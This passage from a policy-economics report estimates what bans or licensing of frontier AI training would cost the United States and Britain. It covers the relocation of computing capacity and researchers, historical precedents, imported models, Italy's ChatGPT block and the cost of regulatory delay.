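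A company could instead ship the chips out of a data centre it already has. Computing equipment makes up 70–80% of the capital cost, and the owner would have to abandon the remaining 20–30% or find a new tenant for the site. A 100-megawatt site full of recent Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month, so three months in transit would cost about $600 million in lost revenue. Few owners would give that up while they could use the chips for inference at home.

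### Where the computing capacity is

The United States has acquired 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share of new capacity reached 78% in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The European Union has less than 5%, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes Britain's share as marginal.

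Other published figures are much closer together. Wu Hequan, a Chinese academician, puts the United States' share of global computing capacity at 46% and China's at 21%, according to Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*. These figures include ordinary servers that cannot train a frontier model, so an estimator should use the figures for AI chips instead.

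China would be the obvious rival to benefit from an American ban, but it has few chips to spare. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of the largest Chinese AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power each building could use, then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were inside. They estimate that the site has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power.

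Under the earlier assumptions, an American freeze would displace research computing in the United States equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s. Rehousing it in China would take 19 sites the size of Huawei's Horinger data center. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page projects that the site will reach only 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028. China has plenty of electricity but too few chips. Huawei cannot make enough even for Chinese customers, and has shelved its plans to sell them abroad for that reason, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

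American export policy could ease or tighten that shortage. A rule from January 2026 allows case-by-case licences for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that it could let through as many as a million. Epoch AI's median estimate is that a further 660,000 H100 equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of all the AI computing there. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites another estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025 alone. Smugglers can therefore get around the controls, but a well-known American laboratory could hardly smuggle its own machines abroad.

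The other route, training in data centres that already exist abroad, is probably the most practical. If about 18% of the world's AI computing power is outside the United States and China, that share was equivalent to roughly 3.6 million H100s at the end of 2025. American cloud companies own much of it and use it partly to serve local customers. If a ban covered only training on American soil, they could train on those machines and serve the local customers from machines that the ban had freed in the United States. The size of the foreign sites would limit this. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined have less computing power than the one Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. A ban that also covered American companies' training abroad would close this route.

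### Where the researchers are

Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026) has the most recent figures, though they leave out China. It counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, 50,460 in India, 48,520 in Germany and 34,370 in Britain. This group is far larger than the one that trains frontier models. The best-known source on elite researchers is the Global AI Talent Tracker by the think tank MacroPolo, which covers researchers with papers at a leading conference in 2022. Of the top fifth, 47% had earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China.

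American laboratories rely on people who have already moved country once and have somewhere to go back to. Foreigners on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. If a ban closed training teams overnight, that limit could drive out people who would have preferred to stay. The government could avoid much of this loss by extending the deadline.

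The net inflow of AI authors and inventors to the United States fell without any ban, from a 12-month rolling average of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Britain's was 5.2. BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026) found that international moves by people with PhDs fell by 19% in a year and that English-speaking destinations lost ground to continental Europe. Anyone who compared arrivals after a ban with those of 2022 would blame the ban for a decline that came before it. Fewer moves may also mean that researchers find it harder to leave.

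Governments can also restrict what their citizens do abroad. Since October 2022, American citizens and residents have needed a licence to support the production of certain advanced chips in China, and some engineers left Chinese companies as a result. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes a much stricter agreement for AI. People from member countries could not fund, teach or carry out banned research anywhere, and could face arrest if they moved to a non-member country to do it. The agreement would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for other countries to hire. MIRI worries that even a few researchers could greatly speed up a foreign programme. Their departure would make almost no difference to national income, though it matters for safety.

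### The stem-cell funding limits of 2001

On 9 August 2001 the US government limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. It lifted the limit in March 2009. Private and state funding stayed legal throughout.

Levine (2008), in *Policy considerations for states supporting stem cell research*, surveyed stem-cell scientists and a comparison group of biomedical researchers in less contentious fields. The stem-cell scientists were relatively mobile, especially those in states with restrictive policies, and strongly preferred permissive states. But the United States does not lose a scientist who moves from a restrictive state to California, whose voters approved $3 billion for the field in 2004. So although the survey is good evidence that scientists care about such rules, it is weak evidence that they emigrate because of them.

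Two studies of research output seem to disagree. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) used citations to track how often American and foreign scientists built on the field's key papers before and after the policy. American output fell 35–40% below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003. Researchers at elite universities and those with foreign partners then drove a recovery. *Progress in human embryonic stem cell research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) compared the field with other stem-cell and genetic research up to 2010 and found no significant effect overall, with American research keeping pace after a brief lag.

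Both findings can be right because they differ mainly in timing. A shortfall concentrated in the first few years can disappear from a comparison over a decade. The early shortfall is more relevant to a two-year AI halt, and it happened without an exodus of scientists. Vakili and colleagues also found more collaboration with scientists in permissive countries, including Britain, Israel and China, so some of the work moved abroad without the scientists moving.

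An AI ban would differ from the stem-cell restrictions in two ways that would push more people abroad. It would apply in every state, so nobody could avoid it by moving to California, and private money could not keep the banned work going. But moving abroad would be harder for AI researchers. A stem-cell scientist could set up a laboratory almost anywhere with a modest grant, while a frontier AI researcher needs an employer with tens of thousands of chips, and very few foreign employers have them.

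### China's mining ban of 2021

Cryptocurrency miners run specialised machines that compete to solve numerical puzzles for payment. China began closing mines in May 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which locates miners by their internet addresses, estimated China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining at about 75% in September 2019, 46% in April 2021 and zero that July. Bitcoin mining worldwide fell by about half within weeks and recovered by the end of the year. Between April and August, the American share rose from 17% to 35% and Kazakhstan's from 8% to 18%.

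By September, China's share had recovered to 22%. The Cambridge researchers think many miners had never stopped and had been hiding behind foreign internet addresses, since nobody could have rebuilt that much capacity in a month. Covert mining thus preserved nearly half of China's former share. Kazakhstan ran short of electricity and cut off miners, and its share had fallen to 13% by January 2022.

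The mining case is roughly an upper limit on how fast AI hardware could leave a country. Each mining machine works independently, needs little more than a socket and a slow connection, and was useless in China after the ban. Training chips have to work together in one large, densely wired site, and they could still earn money at home from inference. Training on that scale would also be much harder to hide, because the cooling equipment that revealed Horinger's size would reveal an illegal site too. Small runs would be easier to conceal. Kazakhstan's shortage also shows how quickly a destination can fill up.

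### Threats to leave

Companies threaten to leave more often than they leave. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI opened an office in Dublin that year. A company can make a threat without spending anything, and the threat may persuade lawmakers to weaken the law, so a company would make one whether or not it meant to leave. Leases, power contracts and staff transfers abroad are better evidence because they cost money.

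Companies can move work abroad even if their headquarters stay put. A company could keep its American address, customers and sales staff and train its models through a foreign subsidiary. If a freeze applied only on American soil, most large laboratories would probably move some of their training this way. If it covered anyone selling in the country, probably none of the five largest would leave, because escaping the freeze would mean giving up their biggest market. Laboratories with no customers have less to lose. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever and two partners founded in 2024, had no product to sell and already had an office in Tel Aviv as well as one in Palo Alto.

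Britain's position is worse because, if it halted development alone, Alphabet could move frontier projects from London to California without any change of ownership and offer the staff transfers.

### Working out the loss

loss from departures = staff affected × share who leave × (income lost + local spillovers lost per person)

Those who stay and move to permitted work also cost the country something if they earn less:

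loss from those who stay = staff affected × share who stay × pay cut

The inputs below are assumptions. Suppose 20,000 people in the United States and 2,000 in Britain work on frontier training, and the three bans affect 10%, 60% and 80% of them, the same shares as for research computing. Suppose also that an American earns $800,000 in frontier work and $500,000 in permitted work, and a Briton £400,000 and £250,000. Spillovers are the hardest input to estimate. The economist Enrico Moretti estimated that each high-tech job in an American city supports about five others there, but most of those people would find other work, so the national loss is much smaller than the city's. For spillovers, the table includes $200,000 for each person who leaves the United States and £100,000 for each who leaves Britain.

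| | Narrow ban | Frontier freeze | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| American staff affected | 2,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
| Share who leave | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Yearly loss from those who leave | $0.4 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Yearly loss from those who stay | $0.5 billion | $3.2 billion | $4.1 billion |
| British staff affected | 200 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Share who leave | 30% | 25% | 30% |
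| Yearly loss from those who leave | £30 million | £150 million | £240 million |
| Yearly loss from those who stay | £21 million | £135 million | £168 million |

Under the narrow ban, a high share of the people affected leave because they are the few most committed to building superintelligence. In the American case, those who stay account for more of the loss than those who leave, because far more people stay. Their pay cut would be smaller if other employers valued their skills more than assumed here.

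Most of this money is already in the estimate of lost investment, which includes pay for frontier work. Emigration adds the difference between a person who leaves and one who stays, which is $700,000 in the United States and £350,000 in Britain. For a freeze, that comes to about $0.8 billion and £105 million a year. If the share who leave is between 2% and 30% in the United States and between 10% and 60% in Britain, the ranges are $0.2–2.5 billion and £42–252 million. The people who remain lose less than that, because they lose the tax and spillovers from a departing researcher but not the researcher's take-home pay.

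A whole company's departure would cost more than the loss of individual researchers. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $46 billion a year. If the company left and a tenth of that revenue stopped being American income, the country would lose $4.6 billion a year, even if American customers kept buying its models. That is nearly four times the loss from 1,200 departing researchers. An estimator who gave this a 5% chance would add about $0.2 billion a year to the expected cost, while a 50% chance would add $2.3 billion, more than the loss from all the researchers.

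## Allowing for frontier AI bought from abroad

All three versions of the ban stop people from training a frontier model inside the country, but none stops them from using one, wherever it was trained. Under a British frontier freeze, an accountant in Leeds could keep subscribing to American models, including ones released after the freeze began. Users would keep most of the productivity gain, and the country would mainly lose the profits, wages and tax that its own producers would have generated.

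### Splitting the gain between users and producers

The country's gain from a new generation of models is what users think it is worth, minus what the country gives up to get it:

national gain = value to users − domestic resources used − payments abroad

Suppose a new generation of models is worth £10 billion a year to British users, who pay £4 billion for it. A British producer would spend £3 billion on staff, buildings and electricity and keep £1 billion as profit. If Britain bans development and buys the same service from an American company, the whole £4 billion goes abroad, but the staff and electricity are free for other uses. In the last column of the table, users can't get the new models, so they run an older open-weight model on British machines.

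| £ billion a year | Made at home | Imported, same price | Imported, price up 25% | New models unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to users | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Domestic resources used | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Payments abroad | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| National gain | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

If Britain imports frontier AI at the same price, users lose nothing, but the country loses the producer's £1 billion profit, including the corporation tax on it. If the staff would earn less in other jobs, their pay cut is a further loss. Britain would also lose any profit the producer made on sales abroad. GDP might fall by the full £4 billion until the staff found other work.

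The older model also limits how much a foreign supplier can charge for the new one. Using the older model leaves users £4 billion better off after costs, so they would stop buying the new one if its price rose above £6 billion. In this example, a price rise therefore cannot hurt the country more than losing the new models would.

### High use without a leading laboratory

Several countries with no leading developer use AI more widely than the United States. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in each quarter. It bases the estimates on anonymised data from its own software, adjusted for internet access and the devices people own. In the second quarter of 2026 the share was 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates, according to البيان's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026). It was 64.3% in Singapore, 33.0%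 in the United States and 18.8% worldwide, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The United States ranked 21st. Britain ranked eighth in the first quarter with 42.2%, about 11 percentage points ahead of the United States, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

The Emirates and France have their own AI developers, though not among the leaders. Norway, Ireland and New Zealand are clearer examples, with usage shares between 43% and 49% in the first quarter. The figures are good evidence that a country can use AI widely without having a frontier laboratory. They are weaker evidence about productivity, because someone who asked a chatbot one question counts the same as someone who uses it all day.

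Income matters much more. In the first quarter, 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) used generative AI, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. Microsoft attributes the gap to electricity, internet access and digital skills. In a rough check using its figures, the North's rate is 1.8 times the South's among everyone of working age, but only about 1.3 times among people with internet access and about 1.2 times among people with basic digital skills. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* adds weak management and institutions to the list of obstacles, and advises developing economies to adapt small, cheap models to local needs instead of building frontier ones.

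AI use also depends on how well models work in the local language. The share of people using AI in South Korea rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than its predecessors. In Japan, where the share is also rising quickly, foreign models' accuracy on professional examinations rose from about 51% for earlier models to over 90% for recent ones. A country that relies on imports therefore needs access to new releases as well as to the models it already has.

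### When a supplier or its government says no

A foreign government can take away access to new releases. The US directive of 12 June 2026 barred only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By several accounts, this was the first export control on particular AI models rather than on chips or other hardware (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, 2026).

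Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, once Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, though some early reports had suggested a long exclusion, including Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic’s most advanced* (2026), four days after the order. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went first to a group of American organisations that the government had approved (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). In July, two unnamed sources told CNBC that the administration had begun to decide which companies could use the latest frontier models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official disputed that the administration approves private releases.

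Most of Fable 5's users moved to an older Claude model, and Hua found no clear loss of output among developers. Some large European companies had already spread their risk. Siemens, Renault and Orange said at a Paris trade fair that they combine American, Chinese and European models to avoid depending on one supplier, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Siemens mentioned DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Nvidia's Nemotron, all of which have open-weight versions. A supplier cannot withdraw an open-weight model that a company has downloaded, though it can stop publishing new ones.

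Austria urged the European Union to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*, 2026). Servers in Europe would not have helped in June, because the order applied to Anthropic as an American company, wherever its servers were.

Delays are more common than outright refusals. Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in the European Union in July 2023, about four months after opening it in Britain and the United States. Under the earlier productivity assumptions, each year of lag behind the frontier would cost Britain £4.5–10.5 billion a year. If every new model arrived three months late, the loss would be about £1.1–2.6 billion a year.

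### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Italy is the best-studied case of a country losing an AI service. On 31 March 2023 its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy until 28 April.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compares the hourly output of programmers in Italy and other European countries, using public records from GitHub, a website where people store and share code. The two groups behaved very similarly on the working days before Italy blocked ChatGPT. Italian output fell by about 50% on the first two working days after the block, then recovered. Activities that ChatGPT can't help with, such as adding a member to a project, hardly changed, which suggests that the block caused the fall.

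Programmers seem to have recovered partly by bypassing the block. Italians suddenly searched much more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, and used Tor, a network that hides its users' location, more. Some of the output may therefore have been lost because programmers spent time setting up these tools.

The 50% figure is probably a poor guide to what ChatGPT was worth, because it covers two days only four months after launch. *Beyond Code* (2025) finds a more plausible immediate fall of 8.7%. That average includes people who kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, so it understates the effect on those who lost access. If a third of users bypassed the block and lost nothing, the rest lost about 13%.

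*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) reports that less experienced programmers at first produced more and better code when ChatGPT was blocked, although the effect shrank within days. ChatGPT may have been distracting them. The block did affect work on closing issues, the bug reports and requests a project receives.

Losing all AI today would probably hurt much more than Italy's block of ChatGPT did in 2023. Programmers now hand whole tasks to AI agents, and Italians lost only one chatbot while tools such as GitHub Copilot stayed legal. The block was also too short to show how a country would adapt over years. It is still useful evidence that people can quickly get round a ban on a foreign service, and that the first days are the most disruptive.

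### Why imports help Britain more than the United States

A permanent freeze would cost Britain an estimated £45–105 billion in year ten if British businesses could not buy better models from abroad. If they could, and the models arrived on time, nearly all of that loss would disappear.

Washington could cut Britain off from American models with or without a ban, so the estimate should include only the extra exposure that the ban creates. Google DeepMind gives Britain little protection at present, since it depends on its American parent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Britain permanently loses access to new American models, and that without a ban British developers could have made up a fifth of the loss. The ban then adds an expected cost of £0.9–2.1 billion in year ten (10% × a fifth × £45–105 billion).

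The United States has no country ahead of it to buy from. Its most likely suppliers would be Chinese laboratories, whose open-weight models are usually some months behind American ones. For about the first year of an American freeze, American models would still be the best in the world, so imports would not help. After that, the benefit of importing would depend on how fast foreign laboratories progressed without new American models to learn from.

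The AI Futures Project estimates that China is about six months behind and would need a year to catch up with American companies that had stopped, which implies that it would progress at roughly half the normal American pace. Chinese models in year ten would then be where American models would have been after four and a half years without a freeze. American users would be five and a half years behind the baseline, which would cost $250–580 billion that year, compared with $450–1,050 billion without imports. If foreign laboratories instead kept up the old American pace, with a lag of six months, the loss would be only $20–50 billion. They might manage this if they hired many of the researchers who left the United States, or if China solved its chip shortage.

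All of this assumes that Congress would let Americans use Chinese models. The Chinese government might tell its companies to stop publishing their best models once those companies led the world. But as long as Chinese laboratories kept publishing, Americans could run the models on their own machines, and most of the money spent on running them would go to American cloud companies.

The United States would also lose exports. If Anthropic earned 30% of its revenue of about $46 billion a year abroad and half of those foreign customers switched to newer foreign models, the country would lose about $7 billion a year in exports from this company alone. Britain has no frontier company of its own with comparable sales.

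### Extending the ban to imports

A government might still want to ban imports. An AI system that it believes is dangerous to run would be no safer for having been trained abroad. A domestic ban with open imports would also send money to foreign laboratories building what the government wants to prevent. An import ban would remove much of the reward for American companies that moved their training to foreign subsidiaries. It would also give other governments a reason to negotiate, as Aguirre's proposed pause is meant to do.

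The cost depends on which ban the government extends. The table gives the loss in year ten, using the same productivity assumptions as before.

| Permanent ban | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier freeze, imports legal and on time | Near zero | $250–580 billion |
| Frontier freeze, imports of better models banned | £45–105 billion | $450–1,050 billion |
| Narrow ban, imports held to the same rules | £4.5–10.5 billion | $45–105 billion |

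Extending a freeze to imports roughly doubles its cost for the United States and accounts for almost all of its cost for Britain. Britain could keep a freeze cheap only by leaving imports legal, but it would then keep using every new American model. Extending the narrow ban costs much less, because foreign companies could still sell any model that met the licensing rules. The figures for the narrow ban assume, as before, that refused and delayed licences remove a tenth of the gain from new models.

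An import ban would also affect some users much more than others. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* notes that many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks. Office workers would therefore mostly lose access, while many people at home would get round the ban within days. The country could suffer much of the productivity loss even though people were still using new foreign models on private computers.

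## Costing a licensing system for frontier training

The estimates so far assume that under a narrow ban, refused and delayed licences would remove a tenth of the gain from new models. The true share could be close to zero or close to all, depending on how the licence works. Paperwork and testing would probably cost a developer a few million dollars per model, but waiting for a decision could cost the country billions.

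### What each step costs a developer

Neither the United States nor Britain licenses frontier training, so the nearest cost figures come from lighter rules. Under a licensing system, a developer would first register a planned training run. The US Commerce Department once proposed quarterly reports of this kind and estimated that they would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours per company if they covered 15 companies, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, describes the same rule as about five companies each sending an email every few months. Industry groups called the department's estimate much too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments firm suggested $570,000 to $815,500 per company. Even at the highest figure, 15 companies would spend about $12 million a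 year in total.

The developer would then have to produce evidence that the model is safe. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of doing this under the strictest rules then proposed in Brussels for general-purpose models. It assumed that five extra staff on San Francisco salaries would test a model trained with 10^24 FLOP for three months, and one trained with 10^26 FLOP for a little over five months. With outside evaluators and documentation, the total was about €0.8 million for the smaller model and €1.4 million for the larger one, or 0.07% of the €2 billion needed to build the larger model. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, so it had a reason to keep the estimate low, and five people seems too few to test a system that can work alone for a day. But even if compliance cost a hundred times as much, it would be 7% of the investment.

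The developer would pay a fee and wait for the review to finish. A licence would probably come with conditions, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft and reporting incidents. Renewal could cost as much as the first application if the regulator repeated every test. A company that updates its model monthly could need twelve reviews a year if each update counted as a new model.

ControlAI's plan would also require licences for products built on frontier models, which would be far more numerous. The closest figures are the European Commission's for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as deciding which students a university admits. It estimated that each application would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 to verify. If 20,000 products needed a full review, the total cost would be €180–290 million. Automatic approval of familiar products would save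 much of the verification cost.

### The dispute over the cost of the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the total cost of complying with the AI Act at €100–500 million by 2025. This was up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, and verification would add another 2–5%. A few months later, ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) put the cost at more than €30 billion. It also predicted that the Act would reduce European investment in AI by 20%, as Tech Monitor reported.

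The larger figure seems to come from misusing a study that the Brussels think tank CEPS helped write for the Commission. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021) explains that the study found compliance costs of 17% for a high-risk system whose developer was not already doing any of the required work. ITIF's paper apparently applied the 17% to all AI investment, although only about a tenth of systems would be high-risk. Correcting for that alone reduces €30 billion to about €3 billion, and the figure would be lower still because most companies already do some of the work.

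The Commission's own range may have been too low. In 2025 it proposed simpler technical documentation for smaller companies, which it expected to save at least €225 million a year, according to Eunews. One simplification seems unlikely to save that much if the whole Act cost €100–500 million, though the two figures cover different years and possibly different companies. The Commission also proposed delaying the high-risk rules by up to 16 months because the standards needed for compliance were not ready (European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025)). A licensing system that opened before its regulator had decided what evidence to accept would have the same problem, except that companies could not train while they waited.

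California and New York have passed lighter laws, which require frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and place the heavier duties on those with more than $500 million of annual revenue (Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026)). The California Legislature's fiscal analysis is little help in costing a licence, because it covers the law's costs to the state and describes several of them as "unknown but potentially significant".

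California's privacy rules show how much the total cost of regulation depends on the number of companies covered. Rinehart reports an official estimate of 120 hours, or about $6,800, for a company's first risk assessment. The Commerce Department expected its frontier rule to take about three times as long per company. But the privacy rules could apply to 52,326 businesses, which would bring their first-year cost to $354 million.

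| Estimate | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | One high-risk application | €9,000–14,500, including verification |
| CEPS | A new quality management system | €193,000–330,000, then €71,400 a year |
| The Future Society | One model of 10^24 FLOP | €0.8 million (1.34% of investment) |
| The Future Society | One model of 10^26 FLOP | €1.4 million (0.07% of investment) |
| Commerce Department, from Rinehart | Quarterly reports by one frontier developer | 333 hours a year |

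### The cost of waiting

None of these figures includes delay. The Future Society counted the salaries of people who test a model for five months, but not what users and the company would lose if the release had to wait for them. For a single model:

cost of delay = (annual profit + annual user benefit) × months lost ÷ 12 − savings from finding faults early

Profit and user benefit here mean the gain over the model people already use. Months of testing that the company would have done anyway do not count as lost time. OpenAI, for example, spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it.

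As an illustration, suppose a new model would bring an extra $4 billion a year in profit to its developer and $16 billion a year in benefits to its users. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance the model has a serious fault that would cost $10 billion if discovered after release, and that a three-month review would find 50% of such faults and a twelve-month review would find 80%.

| | Three-month review | Twelve-month review |
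|---|---|---|
| Profit and user benefit lost | $5.0 billion | $20.0 billion |
| Expected saving from faults found | $0.5 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Net cost | $4.5 billion | $19.2 billion |

The three-month review would pay for itself only if the fault cost at least $100 billion, and the other nine months only if it cost at least $500 billion. Ordinary faults rarely cost that much, so the case for a long review depends on preventing a catastrophe.

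The cost to the whole country depends on whether developers can train the next model while the regulator reviews the last one. If they can, the country stays a fixed amount of time behind where it would have been. Under the earlier productivity assumptions, each year of lag costs the United States $45–105 billion annually. If they have to wait, the lag grows with each generation of models. For example, if a generation takes a year to develop, a three-month wait stretches that to 15 months, so after ten years the country has had eight generations instead of ten and is two years behind.

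| Licensing system | Years behind in year ten | American output lost in year ten |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month review, next model proceeds | 0.25 | $11–26 billion |
| Twelve-month review, next model proceeds | 1 | $45–105 billion |
| Three-month review, next model waits | 2 | $90–210 billion |
| Twelve-month review, next model waits | 5 | $225–525 billion |
| No licence ever granted | 10 | $450–1,050 billion |

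The earlier assumption that a narrow ban removes a tenth of the gain therefore matches a twelve-month review that does not delay the next model. A tenth is too high for a fast regulator and much too low for a slow one that approves training runs one at a time. A twelve-month review would also last longer than the American lead over China, so American developers could lose customers to Chinese ones.

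American companies have already fought over this kind of delay. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. A draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump had rejected the draft, fearing it "could dull America's edge", according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*. If every frontier model arrived 90 days late instead of 14, the extra delay would cost $9–22 billion a year. The real difference would be smaller, since companies could do some of their own testing in that time.

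### What medicines can teach

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs one of the best-measured licensing systems. It aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug within ten months of accepting it for review, and on a priority application within six. In 2025 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge these fees and hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews were worth $14–31 billion to patients and companies. Measured in years of life, they put the benefit at 140,000–310,000 and the loss from approved drugs that were later withdrawn for safety reasons at 56,000 at most. Faster review was therefore probably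 worth its risks, though a drug that harms some of its users is a much smaller danger than the one a superintelligence ban is meant to prevent.

Hiring more staff to speed up frontier reviews could save far more than it costs. Cutting a month from every review would save the United States about $4–9 billion a year, while 500 more staff at $400,000 each would cost $0.2 billion. Winter and Bullock would accept almost any public spending on regulatory capacity for a similar reason.

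Drug licensing also shows that gathering evidence can take much longer than reviewing it. A new drug typically takes about eight years to get from its first human trial to approval, and about one in eight drugs that enter trials is approved. Nuclear power follows the same pattern. NuScale, an American company, spent more than $500 million preparing the application for its small reactor design, which the regulator then reviewed in about three and a half years. A safety case for AI that had to rule out rare disasters might cost closer to what NuScale spent than to The Future Society's €1.4 million.

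The FDA's timetable would do more damage in AI. A ten-month review takes up little of a drug's profitable life, because a drug usually has more than a decade of patent protection left when it reaches the market, but a frontier model may be among the best for only a few months. There is also no agreed test for whether a model is close to superintelligence, whereas drug trials have agreed measures of success, such as survival. And unlike a drug, a model could endanger the public while it is still inside the company that trains it, so a regulator would have to act before training as well as before release.

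### Whether licensing protects large companies

Critics argue that licensing slows everyone and protects the companies that can afford it. Rinehart warns that compliance costs could fall disproportionately on smaller innovators, and The Future Society's figures support this. Documentation costs €360,000 whatever the model's size, so total compliance costs are 1.34% of the investment in a 10^24 FLOP model, 19 times the share for a 10^26 FLOP model. Still, an added cost of 1.34% is unlikely to stop a company that can raise €60 million to build a model.

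Delay is a bigger threat to competition. An established company can keep selling its existing models during a twelve-month review. A start-up with no product that spends $100 million a month would need another $1.2 billion from investors, who would also have to believe that the regulator will grant the licence.

Suppose Americans spend $100 billion a year on frontier AI, and licensing keeps out a competitor that would have lowered prices by 5%. Most of the extra money users pay goes to American companies, so it is a transfer within the country. If users also buy 5% less, they forgo services worth about $5 billion that would have cost perhaps $2.5 billion to provide, and the country loses the other $2.5 billion. In Britain, the extra payments would also be a loss, because they would mostly go to American companies.

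The state laws exempt companies with little revenue from their heavier duties. A similar exemption from licensing would help start-ups, but it would also exempt a laboratory like Safe Superintelligence, whose work a narrow ban is meant to stop. A threshold based on computation would catch such a laboratory, though it needs regular updates. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, but Winter and Bullock note that it would have been out of date within months, when DeepSeek matched leading models after spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. ControlAI's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would instead cover more companies as computing gets cheaper, which would make the system more expensive to run.

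### Which design choices matter most

OpenAI thinks oversight can be cheap, as do Winter and Bullock, but neither proposes a licence. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would make developers submit the most capable models to a federal evaluation before release. The evaluator could recommend changes but could not block a model, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Winter and Bullock expect reporting, audits and testing to impose "only negligible burdens", but they reject a licensing system modelled on the FDA because, they argue, governments are bad at predicting technology and rules are hard to change once adopted. Their estimate is plausible for the measures they support, but it does not apply to a licence that a regulator can refuse.

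A narrow ban needs the power to refuse a licence. In September 2026, senators were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, with a right of appeal to a federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Blocking a release would waste whatever the company had spent on training. Refusing a licence before training would avoid that waste, but the regulator would have to judge a model that does not exist yet.

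Much also depends on what happens when the regulator misses its deadline. Under OpenAI's rule the company can then proceed, which limits the delay, but a government could disable the system by underfunding the evaluator. If a missed deadline meant refusal, the same underfunding would stop frontier training. A compromise would let the regulator extend the deadline once, for a stated reason, and then require it to issue a decision that the company can appeal.

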